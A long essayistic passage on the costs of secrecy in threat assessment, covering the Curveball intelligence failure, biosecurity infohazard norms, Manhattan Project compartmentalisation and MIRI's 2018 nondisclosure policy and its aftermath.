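The false belief that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks had far larger consequences. It came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, whom Germany's intelligence service controlled. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq.

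The secrecy in this case was meant to protect a source, not to keep ideas from attackers, but it had a similar effect because the people who relied on the claim could not test it. A US commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that Germany had refused the Americans direct access to Curveball, saying that he would not speak to them and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. Germany also withheld the original transcripts of his interviews, according to the National Security Archive. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to look for medical signs that he had been near a biological accident. The tests were inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.

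The defence unit that passed on Curveball's reports did not try to vet him, because it saw its role as relaying information and left the judgement to analysts. The analysts found his story consistent and technically plausible, but those were the only things they could judge.

People who doubted Curveball didn't know how much their doubts mattered. In autumn 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief told the commission that he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the story. The October 2002 intelligence estimate attributed the claim to several sources. Besides Curveball, two had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a third a fabricator but had failed to recall his report, so analysts kept using it. Senior officials later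 disagreed about who had warned whom. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

Secrecy also made it easy to explain away contrary evidence. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When years of UN searches found no laboratories, the CIA, in a memorandum, took this as a sign that they were "well hidden". By that reasoning, no search could count as evidence that the laboratories didn't exist.

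Fairly ordinary checks eventually disproved the story. After the invasion, investigators learned from Curveball's former supervisors that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed in 1998. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The agency formally withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the war began.

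The commission blamed secrecy in part, but put most weight on the analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, which led them to treat one unvetted source as enough for "high confidence". The analysts had some reason to be suspicious, having misjudged Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. In the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five German intelligence officials say they warned the Americans that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. Those officials had their own reputations to protect, but their statements fit the commission's account, in which Curveball's claims were presented with more certainty the further they got from him.

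A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe Curveball, that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. The commission's report repeated this mistaken claim. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, then looked into it and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up or produced any biological agent; apparently there were only drawings.

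### Who gets to assess the threat

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how social conditions shape science, interviewed intelligence analysts and policymakers about cases like this one. *'Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death'* (Vogel, 2008) traces the error to the analysts' assumptions about future threats and to how they presented those threats, including the dramatic pictures in Powell's speech. *A New Framework for Assessing Bioweapons Threats* (Vogel, 2013) compares the Iraqi laboratories with Soviet work on anthrax and two experiments in building genomes, and finds blind spots in American assessments since the 1990s.

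Practical skill is the main factor that risk estimates overlook. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* describes how virologists in New York assembled a polio virus from commercially available materials in 2002. Many people feared that a terrorist could follow the published method. But the experiment depended on one reagent, and the team had to learn by look and feel when it was ready. Other people who had the written protocol and free access to materials tried and failed, so they saw less danger than people who had only read the method.

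Vogel's examples are more than a decade old, and they are better evidence of how assessors go wrong than of how hard such work is today. She also takes a side in the argument, favouring a model in which biotechnology advances slowly and unevenly. Gerald Epstein, then a US homeland security official, described the rival model at a 2012 workshop she helped to arrange. In that model, materials and expertise spread quickly and the threat grows with them.

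After the Iraq failure, the US government brought more outsiders into its secret assessments. In 2006 it set up a Biological Sciences Experts Group to advise the intelligence agencies. Vogel found no indication that the group included historians or social scientists. Adding more biologists helps catch biological mistakes, but people with similar training tend to miss the same things. A closed system can have many people review an assessment and still include no one likely to object to it.

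Access to information was also uneven in the H5N1 bird flu dispute. Vogel wrote for PRI (2016) that key intelligence units did not see the scientific manuscripts or the deliberations of the government's biosecurity advisory board, and that the intelligence agencies became involved only after the board had made its first recommendations. In a brief for the Belfer Center, Vogel reported that the board itself could not assess the practical know-how behind the experiments, which it needed to do to judge whether a terrorist could repeat them.

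### A short list of approved ideas

Students entering biosecurity often see only the field's conclusions, without the kind of reports that intelligence analysts could argue over. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post, quotes a researcher who thinks some junior people fixate on a "gospel" of interventions, a small number of ideas that seem approved and safe to think about. The researcher had been asked "are you going to do PPE or UVC?" too many times (PPE is personal protective equipment, such as respirators, and UVC is ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air). The researcher believed that many other promising defences existed and that even some experienced people were reluctant to explore them.

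This is one anonymous person's impression, unsupported by any survey, and the list may be short because those ideas are the best. But two people who replied to the post described something similar in their own careers. One worked on ultraviolet light partly because it had little potential for misuse and so required no secrecy. They suspected a more sensitive technology might do more good, but had avoided it because of "infohazard vibes". The other had started working on protective equipment "by deference" and wondered whether that had been an unlucky choice.

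The habit of hiding threat models can begin when experts warn newcomers off a topic without giving reasons. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish report that people shut down conversations this way even when the information is already available.

Copied opinions look just like independent ones. Suppose a newcomer has no view on an intervention and meets five experts who like it, each of whom is right about such questions 70% of the time. If the five formed their views independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, and the newcomer can be almost 99% confident. If four of them simply trusted the first, the newcomer should be only 70% confident. Where people can talk freely, the newcomer can ask each expert for reasons and notice that they all come from the same person.

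### What 80 million respirators would cost

The post examines one item from the list, a stockpile of powered respirators, which use a fan to blow filtered air to the wearer. Supplying 1% of the world's population would take 80 million respirators. At $500 each, which the post calls a low price, they would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost $8 billion a year, not counting storage and management. That is about eight times the 2024 estimate of all philanthropic spending on biosecurity.

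Whether this is good value depends on what the respirators would protect people from. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving a life is worth $1 million, and that the respirators save every user whom the pandemic would otherwise have killed. The stockpile would then pay for itself at these odds:

| Share of users who would otherwise die | Lives saved | Yearly chance of such a pandemic needed to break even |
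|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 800,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 50% | 40 million | 0.02% |

These calculations leave out a potentially large benefit. If the users are nurses, farmers and power engineers, protecting them could keep many other people alive. The calculations also leave out the chance that the respirators would fail, arrive late or go to the wrong people.

Past pandemics give a reader some idea of the odds in the first two rows. For the last row, the reader needs to know whether anyone could make a disease that deadly, how likely they are to try, and whether a respirator would stop it. Advocates often won't discuss these questions. One legislator might accept a yearly chance of 0.1% on trust while another believes the true figure is a hundred times lower. According to the last row, the first should buy the stockpile and the second should not, and neither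 has evidence to show the other.

### Ranking pandemics, nuclear war and AI

The same difficulty affects choices between fields. The post argues that people can't compare biological risk with AI risk without discussing concrete threat models, and that even thinking about whether a pandemic could cause extinction may be hazardous. Newcomers to AI safety could read a thriving online discussion among researchers, while newcomers to biosecurity were more likely to be asked for their trust.

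Hidden threat models can lead people to pay too little attention to biological risk as well as too much. A community organiser who replied to the post said that group members, including biologists and engineers who would suit the field, often dismissed biological risk and moved on to other causes. Neither they nor the organiser had seen the threat models that worried the specialists.

Published forecasts don't settle the ranking. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Another reply to the 2023 post used its results to compare two of the dangers:

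| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while the experts thought the pathogen was nearly twice as likely as nuclear war. The experts gave higher estimates for both risks, about seven times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war and 100 times their estimate for pathogens. These forecasts predate the latest AI models.

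Other estimates in the same discussion are just as far apart. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over the century from 2021, while 80,000 Hours estimated existential biological risk at around 0.1% and said it had not thought about this in detail. Existential risk can include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so these estimates are not strictly comparable with the tournament's.

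The disagreement affects where donors should give. The reply interprets 80,000 Hours' estimates to mean that the world spends roughly three times as much on nuclear security as on preventing catastrophic pandemics, after adjusting for quality. If the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending, the experts' figures imply that a dollar does about 5.5 times as much good in biosecurity as in nuclear security. The superforecasters' figures imply that it does only 0.4 times as much, so donors who accept them should fund nuclear work.

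### How much weight hidden evidence deserves

The forecasts fit two explanations. The experts may have given such high figures for pathogens because they knew things that the superforecasters did not, or people who already worry about engineered pandemics may be more likely to become experts on them and then hear few objections.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who turned to biology in 2023 in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, thinks the high estimates are exaggerated. His doubts are chiefly about extinction. A disease would have to reach and kill almost everyone, including people in remote places, which is much harder than causing a terrible pandemic. Anyone who gives extinction a probability of several per cent should therefore give the public a good argument, and Thorstad doesn't find one in the published work.

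The community organiser found Thorstad's post "somewhat disappointing" but had no threat model to offer in response. Another participant, who favoured caution about information, conceded part of the argument. They found it fairly difficult to show that biology threatens human existence rather than risking a lesser catastrophe, and guessed that any path to extinction would involve civilisation collapsing after a deliberate attack. They also thought this distinction matters much less outside effective altruism, where few people would consider a danger unimportant because some people would survive it.

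Outsiders shouldn't ignore insiders who say that their best evidence is secret, but how much outsiders should change their estimate of the risk depends on how often insiders would raise the same alarm if the risk were low. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that insiders would report alarming secret evidence 90% of the time if it were. If insiders would also report such evidence 10% of the time when the risk is low, their report should raise the outsider's estimate to 50%. If they would do so 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

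Outsiders can't easily measure that false-alarm rate. Type H and Curveball were both false alarms to some degree, but they are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often such claims fail. Some secret suspicions prove correct. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. After a senior official defected that August, Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents before the Gulf War. The inspectors' claim was about specific purchases, so they could check it without relying on anyone's reputation. A general assurance that things are worse than the public knows can't be checked this way and deserves much less weight.

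Hidden evidence may also be reassuring. A laboratory that discovers why a dangerous method fails may keep the reason secret, because an attacker could use it to make the method work. Outsiders therefore can't assume that all the evidence they haven't seen would make them more worried.

The organiser saw three options: ask people to defer, describe some credible threats without creating a hazard, or accept that biosecurity will get too little attention. One participant thought the second option would be hard, because a threat model detailed enough to convince a sceptic might do more harm than good. Another suggested describing a lesser threat and adding that worse ones exist. That would give outsiders a minimum they could check, though they would have to take the rest on trust.

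Full disclosure wouldn't end every disagreement either. In a 2019 article, the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the field focus on the wrong risks. One reader of the 2023 discussion thought this dispute had little to do with secret details, because both sides could agree that the worst engineered pandemics are very unlikely in the near future and still disagree about how much to care about unlikely disasters and the longer term.

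### Whether broad defences avoid the problem

Advocates of broad defences would answer that the public doesn't need the details. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that natural pandemics justify most plans for responding to a biological catastrophe, and laboratory accidents justify many of the plans for preventing one, so advocates need to mention deliberate attacks with engineered pathogens only for a very small remainder. The participant added that policymakers rarely calculate expected values, so hearing about a stronger threat might not change their minds, except perhaps in defence and national security departments.

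This is a good answer when a measure is cheap or brings large benefits in ordinary times. Cleaner indoor air reduces everyday illness, and a government's ability to make new vaccines quickly will be useful in the next natural pandemic. People can support these measures, or a modest stockpile of basic masks, without a secret briefing. The same participant thought that the risk of accidental releases could probably justify developing very good respirators too.

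Developing a good respirator is much cheaper than buying 80 million of them. Natural pandemics and accidents may justify the first few million for hospital staff. Whether to buy the next 70 million depends on how likely a much deadlier disease is, and advocates keep that part of their case private. If they cite natural pandemics in public but base the quantity on an engineered one, the public can't check whether the quantity is right.

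Planners still have to choose which broad defence to buy first. Respirators and ultraviolet light help against airborne diseases, but not against contaminated food. A stockpile is most useful if a pandemic begins without warning, while even a fast vaccine programme needs time. To divide a fixed budget among these defences, a planner needs some idea of how the threat would spread and how quickly. A planner who also funds nuclear or AI safety needs to know how likely the threat is.

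The stockpiled botulinum antitoxin was a broad defence, made to cover all seven known types of the toxin. It also covered the supposed eighth, as advocates of broad defences might have predicted. But only scientists who had studied that toxin could tell doctors that one vial might not be enough.

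## What secrecy does inside a research group

People inside a secret project can lack information they need, just as outsiders do. Their leaders may worry that a trusted colleague will talk carelessly or turn out to be a spy, so they limit what each colleague learns. They usually do this through compartmentalisation, dividing the project so that each worker knows only one part of it. Under an accompanying rule called "need to know", even trusted people receive only the information their own task requires.

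The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to release it, as with the unilateralist's curse. Dividing the work into compartments limits the damage from a leak more than it prevents one. If the leaders divide a project into ten equal parts and nobody else knows more than one, any one of the others can leak only a tenth of it. But only the leaders can see how the parts fit together, and they may not notice when someone working on one part knows something that people working on another urgently need.

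### General Groves's rules

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of it in September 1942, wrote in his memoir that each member thoroughly understood his own part in the effort, "that, and nothing more" (quoted by the blog Isegoria, 2025). According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves alone knew about the whole project, and he controlled its pace, priorities and direction.

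Many of the scientists were used to exchanging ideas freely and rebelled against the restrictions. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists from different groups could discuss each other's problems, though the laboratory stayed closed to the outside world. The stricter limits on internal discussion still applied to many technicians there and to the factories elsewhere.

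*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) points out that General Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. A rule that frustrated physicists may have seemed acceptable to someone who was also responsible for huge factories and for catching spies.

### The computing group that sped up

The most famous story about the harm done by need-to-know rules comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. His talk *Los Alamos From Below*, given long after the war, describes a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy different bomb designs would release. The army had picked many of the operators for their engineering ability but told them nothing about the work, so they punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months.

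Feynman thought the operators had to know what they were doing. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture explaining the work. The operators now knew, for example, that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. Feynman recalls that they began to work at night without supervision and invented several of the programs the group used. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate of one every three months.

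One of their inventions dealt with mistakes. Each problem was a deck of about 50 cards that went through the machines in cycles, one for each step of the calculation. If a card had a wrong number on it, the group used to go back and repeat the work. The operators noticed that a mistake affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle and spread a little further in each later one. So they made a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake and ran it separately. It went round faster than the full deck, caught up with it and replaced the spoiled cards. Nobody had ordered them to do this, and a supervisor who did not follow the calculation could hardly have thought of it.

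These figures are one participant's recollection, but other evidence supports part of the story. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, reports that the group went from less than one problem a month to twelve in the four months from April to July 1945. That is also three a month, so the two accounts agree on the later rate, but they may differ on the earlier one. If the group had been finishing almost one problem a month, its rate rose only a little over threefold. In a third account, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a more than fourfold improvement.

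It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the lecture. Archer attributes a major part of the improvement to running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that no machine stood idle. This is consistent with Feynman's explanation, because in Archer's account the operators found these efficiencies after they learned what the work was for. But other things had also changed. Faster multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents that he had stopped supervising anyone. By the spring everyone was working towards the first bomb test, in July.

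Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, because the group had finished nothing in March. If so, the new machines and the new supervisor had not been enough by themselves. But Archer seems to have guessed this date from the jump in output, so the jump can't also be evidence that the lecture caused it. Archer's history confirms that the group sped up a great deal, but its source for the lecture's effect is Feynman himself.

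Some improvements did not depend on the lecture. John Johnston, the group's repairman, suggested the faster multipliers in May 1944, having seen a prototype at IBM. Secrecy had also complicated his arrival. Nobody was allowed to tell IBM where its machines were going, so the company couldn't send anyone to assemble them. Instead it named its best repairman, Johnston, whom the army had already drafted, and the army posted him to Los Alamos. He arrived three days after the machines, and by then Feynman and two colleagues had assembled them.

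### A danger the factory could not see

Feynman tells another story, in which the need-to-know rule hid a danger from everyone who could have dealt with it. The project was building plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. The senior people there knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked, and most of their workers did not even know what they were separating.

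Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and watch. The army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked if they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

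The army had considered the risk of an explosion and concluded that there was no danger, because it knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But it did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. According to Feynman, a chain reaction in water needs less than a tenth as much material, perhaps only a hundredth. The radiation from such a reaction could kill people nearby, although the reaction would not destroy a city as a bomb could.

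Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely sit together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the engineers what to do without explaining the physics. Following Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman answered that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers fully understood the problem. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

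A list of rules might have been enough for the boxes Feynman had seen, but the engineers were designing a new plant and had to apply the physics to pipes, tanks and valves that did not exist yet. After the lecture they set up their own groups to do the calculations. Feynman enjoys telling this story and comes out of it very well, so he may have embellished some of the details over the years. But the army's mistake is easy to believe. It asked the only safety question it knew how to ask, and its own policy kept the physicists who knew a better one in New Mexico.

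Feynman's memories also include the best argument for Groves's side. He once borrowed a car from a friend in his dormitory, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy and had been using the car to carry secrets to Santa Fe. A spy can learn a lot in a laboratory where scientists talk freely, and stricter rules might have limited what Fuchs could learn from his colleagues. But Fuchs was a theorist working on the design of the bomb, and stricter rules could not have stopped him from learning what he needed for his own job.

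### MIRI closes its research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked since the early 2000s on how to keep smarter-than-human AI from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 it stopped publishing most of its research, though no law required it to. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to do this, in a field where people routinely post their papers online for free.

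Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in his post *2018 Update*. Most research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

The reasons depend on the kind of research MIRI was doing. Soares called it "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, for example, but a student today can learn to think about it clearly. MIRI wanted to make similar progress on what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. In 2017 it also began looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than common machine learning methods.

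Soares worried that this work could help people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared two older ideas, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds, so that you always know how large your rounding error might be. It is useful for safety and doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that spreading them might do harm if they were like probability theory. He thought it was very difficult to know in advance which kind of insight you had, and that this justified delays, perhaps very long ones.

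He also thought secrecy would help researchers think. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone agreed to share nothing outside, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Oppenheimer had wanted similarly open discussion among scientists at Los Alamos, while Groves wanted to restrict what each of them knew.

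The evidence for this benefit is thin, since it consists of researchers' own reports, and a retreat differs from an ordinary week in many ways besides secrecy. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) discussed why small research retreats produce so many good conversations and suggested that much of their energy comes from their novelty and fixed length.

The third reason was time. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the ideas in a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that explaining half-formed ideas to a sceptical audience would take a lot of effort and give most readers little.

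Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with people. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have helped them, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell if the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would itself be a nuisance, socially and practically. MIRI would also lose collaboration with a few outsiders who cared about the same problems, which he called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full and still make progress significantly faster.

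### Jessica Taylor's account

Soares had described a group that was closed to outsiders but open inside. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the new policy, remembered something closer to Groves's system. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI's leaders came to believe in 2017 that human-level AI might arrive soon, and that the organisation became very secretive. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) She learned almost nothing about the secret projects that many of her colleagues worked on.

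Taylor recalled that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to discuss their work with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

This arrangement puts a heavy burden on the executive. A group of twelve researchers contains 66 pairs, and any pair might discover over lunch that one of them has solved the other's problem. If the researchers can't ask each other, the executive has to understand all twelve projects well enough to spot every useful connection. Groves was in a similar position on a much larger scale, and nobody on his staff noticed the problem with the water.

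Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that serious discussion of the question would make AI come sooner. She found that this made the secrecy itself hard to criticise, since she could not openly discuss the beliefs behind it. She later published forecasting work much like the post she had planned, and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. By 2024 MIRI was publishing forecasts too. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. This suggests that a forecast was never dangerous by itself, though it doesn't prove that the earlier caution was wrong, because AI was being widely discussed by then.

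Taylor also wrote publicly about a mental health crisis in 2017, to which she believed the environment at MIRI had contributed.

Some people who replied thought the secrecy rules sounded normal. One commenter pointed out that armies and intelligence agencies routinely share information only with people who need to know it, and that ordinary companies do the same with personnel complaints and future budgets. They do this to limit the damage when a secret gets out, and they accept lost productivity as a side effect. Another commenter explained that in classified work even a project's existence can be secret, so a rule against asking about it would not be strange. A third had the impression that many MIRI researchers liked the rules because they made life simpler.

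The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who finds the rules sinister, but it doesn't show whether they were good for research. Even at Los Alamos, which was as secret as any place in the world, the director thought his scientists had to talk to each other. The comparison also leaves out how much depends on the details, as one of the commenters acknowledged. For example, people who do classified work usually have somebody to ask when they aren't sure what is secret.

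In the comments on Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He addressed only conversations in which she had cited him, and was not certain he had identified the right ones. Taylor answered that the events were years old and nobody's memory is perfect, and she admitted one factual error about another matter. A MIRI employee whose time there had not overlapped with Taylor's complained that the post made it hard to separate what Taylor had seen from how she interpreted it.

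The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had replied to Taylor's first post, arguing that she was wrong to blame MIRI and CFAR for several people's mental health crises and that the influence of a particular person outside both organisations better explained them. He later added a correction after speaking to that person, who disagreed. The two agreed that a group of related cases had occurred in one part of the same social network, but that the person might not have been central to that part. They were still trying to establish what had happened. Taylor acknowledged that this person was a friend, and that wanting to protect the friend had probably made her second post more lawyerly.

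That argument was about what caused the crises and had little bearing on Taylor's description of the secrecy rules. Her description is specific, and the commenters who defended such rules didn't find it implausible. But it is one person's memory of a period before the 2018 policy, so it can't show how that policy worked in practice.

### How the closed research turned out

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. One reason was that it was going too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments.

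Two years earlier Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed the research up. The project's failure does not show that secrecy was the cause. Soares was not sure what had gone wrong, and he listed three possibilities, none of which was secrecy: MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. Secrecy could still have made the first or third problem worse, because outsiders might have noticed a mistake. But MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of modern AI with a small team, and such an attempt would probably fail even if all the work were public. No other group was doing the same work in public for comparison, and MIRI was just as gloomy about most of the alignment research that others were publishing.

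The failure did make one drawback of secrecy worse. When a published research programme fails, outsiders can work out why. Here only MIRI could do that, and its leaders couldn't decide between three very different explanations. Other researchers with a similar idea have little way of knowing whether they are about to repeat the same mistake.

Soares had also predicted that secrecy would make fundraising harder, but this did not seem to hurt MIRI much at first. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. An organisation that hides its work can manage without the public's trust if a few large donors trust it, but it then depends heavily on them.

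In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the release of ChatGPT and its successors had made the public and politicians much more willing to listen to warnings. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Secrecy had suited MIRI in 2018, when Soares wrote that it was not trying to persuade or influence anyone. The new strategy required it to persuade people, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

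### What donors can judge

Late in 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of what the organisation had produced in recent years and what it had cost. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still disclose each one's general type, the hours spent on it, whether it was still going and whether it had led to anything.

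A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that people overestimate how much the organisation has withheld for safety reasons. The employee said MIRI doesn't publish complete lists mainly because it wants the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one. Some donors are happy to fund a series of long shots, the employee added, and those who want a specific, predictable product should give MIRI less. The reader objected that other organisations also change direction often but still have to explain which projects succeeded and how they can tell.

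The reader had assumed that MIRI was mostly protecting dangerous ideas, but the employee said it was mostly protecting its flexibility. As with the biosecurity gatekeepers, outsiders could not tell which. The reader's suggestion would have helped in both cases, because the number of hours spent on a project reveals almost nothing about the ideas in it.

The employee did go on to name two clear successes, the book and MIRI's earlier theoretical research on the nature of agents. The employee said that an ambitious research push, in about 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Both successes were public, while MIRI kept most of its research private during the failed push. This is only weak evidence against secrecy, because anyone naming successes to a stranger will choose ones the stranger can see.

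## What exclusion costs newcomers, partners and governments

Donors who can't judge a closed project can give their money to an open one. People who want to work on the danger themselves are worse off, because they first have to find out what it is.

### Newcomers who can't learn what the problem is

Expert 3, one of the biosecurity specialists who spoke anonymously to 80,000 Hours, entered the field and found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because colleagues weren't willing to spell it out. The expert blames a mistaken belief that a few people from very similar backgrounds can solve it well alone. In this expert's view, secrecy leaves fewer people working on the worst biological risks and makes others doubt that the risks are serious. People who meet obstacles that nobody will explain grow resentful, and some ridicule the field instead of joining it.

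Expert 3 has also met many early-career researchers outside effective altruism who were delighted to hear that anyone worked on these dangers. They had worried that somebody might misuse their own research. Some hadn't known the field existed, and others had tried to join it but didn't know the right people.

When the field misses these researchers, it loses their knowledge as well as their labor. A virologist who worries about her own results may have noticed a hazard before anyone else, and she knows the laboratory work well enough to judge how hard it would be to repeat. If she can't find anyone to consult, she has to decide alone whether to publish. The custom of asking senior people first is meant to prevent this, but it only works for researchers who know whom to ask.

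Expert 3 gives no figures, and nobody knows how many such researchers gave up. Expert 7 describes a similar problem among people already in the field. It is hard to set priorities without a detailed understanding of your job, and Expert 7 thinks this is much worse for people one or two levels down. Expert 7 calls it very demoralising and believes it contributes to many of the psychological difficulties of people in biosecurity.

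Expert 3 would tell people in key disciplines, from engineering to social science, without announcing the information publicly, because others will rediscover the ideas anyway. It is harder to decide how much to tell recruits before they join. Someone deciding whether to leave a career in vaccine research for biosecurity needs to hear the reasons before choosing, but that is when insiders have the least cause to trust them.

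### Companies that can't check for what they don't know

Companies that make DNA to order are outsiders, but they already have to judge whether a customer could turn a requested sequence into a weapon. They can ask the government for help, but according to Expert 5, it gives them only some of the sequences it believes may be dangerous. A company might therefore receive an order for a sequence that worries the government and not know about the danger.

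Expert 5 complains that the government treats the people who police the step from digital information to biological material as "untrusted third parties", and considers this probably the best argument against the way people handle information hazards. Expert 5 doubts that a terrorist could build the Ebola virus from its published genome, partly because companies can detect orders for that DNA. That reason doesn't apply to a sequence the companies were never given.

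The government has reason to hesitate, because a list of dangerous sequences that few people have recognised would be very useful to an attacker, and each company that receives it could leak it. Suppose there is a 2% chance over ten years that an attacker who already knows a secret sequence will order it from one of 50 companies, and that any of them would stop the order if it knew the sequence was dangerous. Telling all 50 removes that 2% risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the sequence, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Sharing is then safer unless a leak would raise the chance of an attack by more than about 5 percentage points.

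A leak might add less than that, since all 50 companies would by then be checking for the sequence. It might add more if attackers could make the DNA themselves or buy it from a company that doesn't check. The government can also make a leak less likely through managed access, by telling only vetted staff under set conditions. But keeping the sequence from the companies doesn't protect anyone against an attacker who already has it, and that is the kind of attacker the companies are best placed to stop.

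### Advocates who can't give their reasons

Governments can also be outsiders when experts see a danger that only public money or new rules can reduce. Expert 9 argues that openness matters most in these cases, because such vulnerabilities usually don't go away on their own. The expert's example is the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Expert 9 chose to publicise the risk that someone would synthesise smallpox itself, because the expert thought that it was getting too little attention and that governments had policies available to deal with it.

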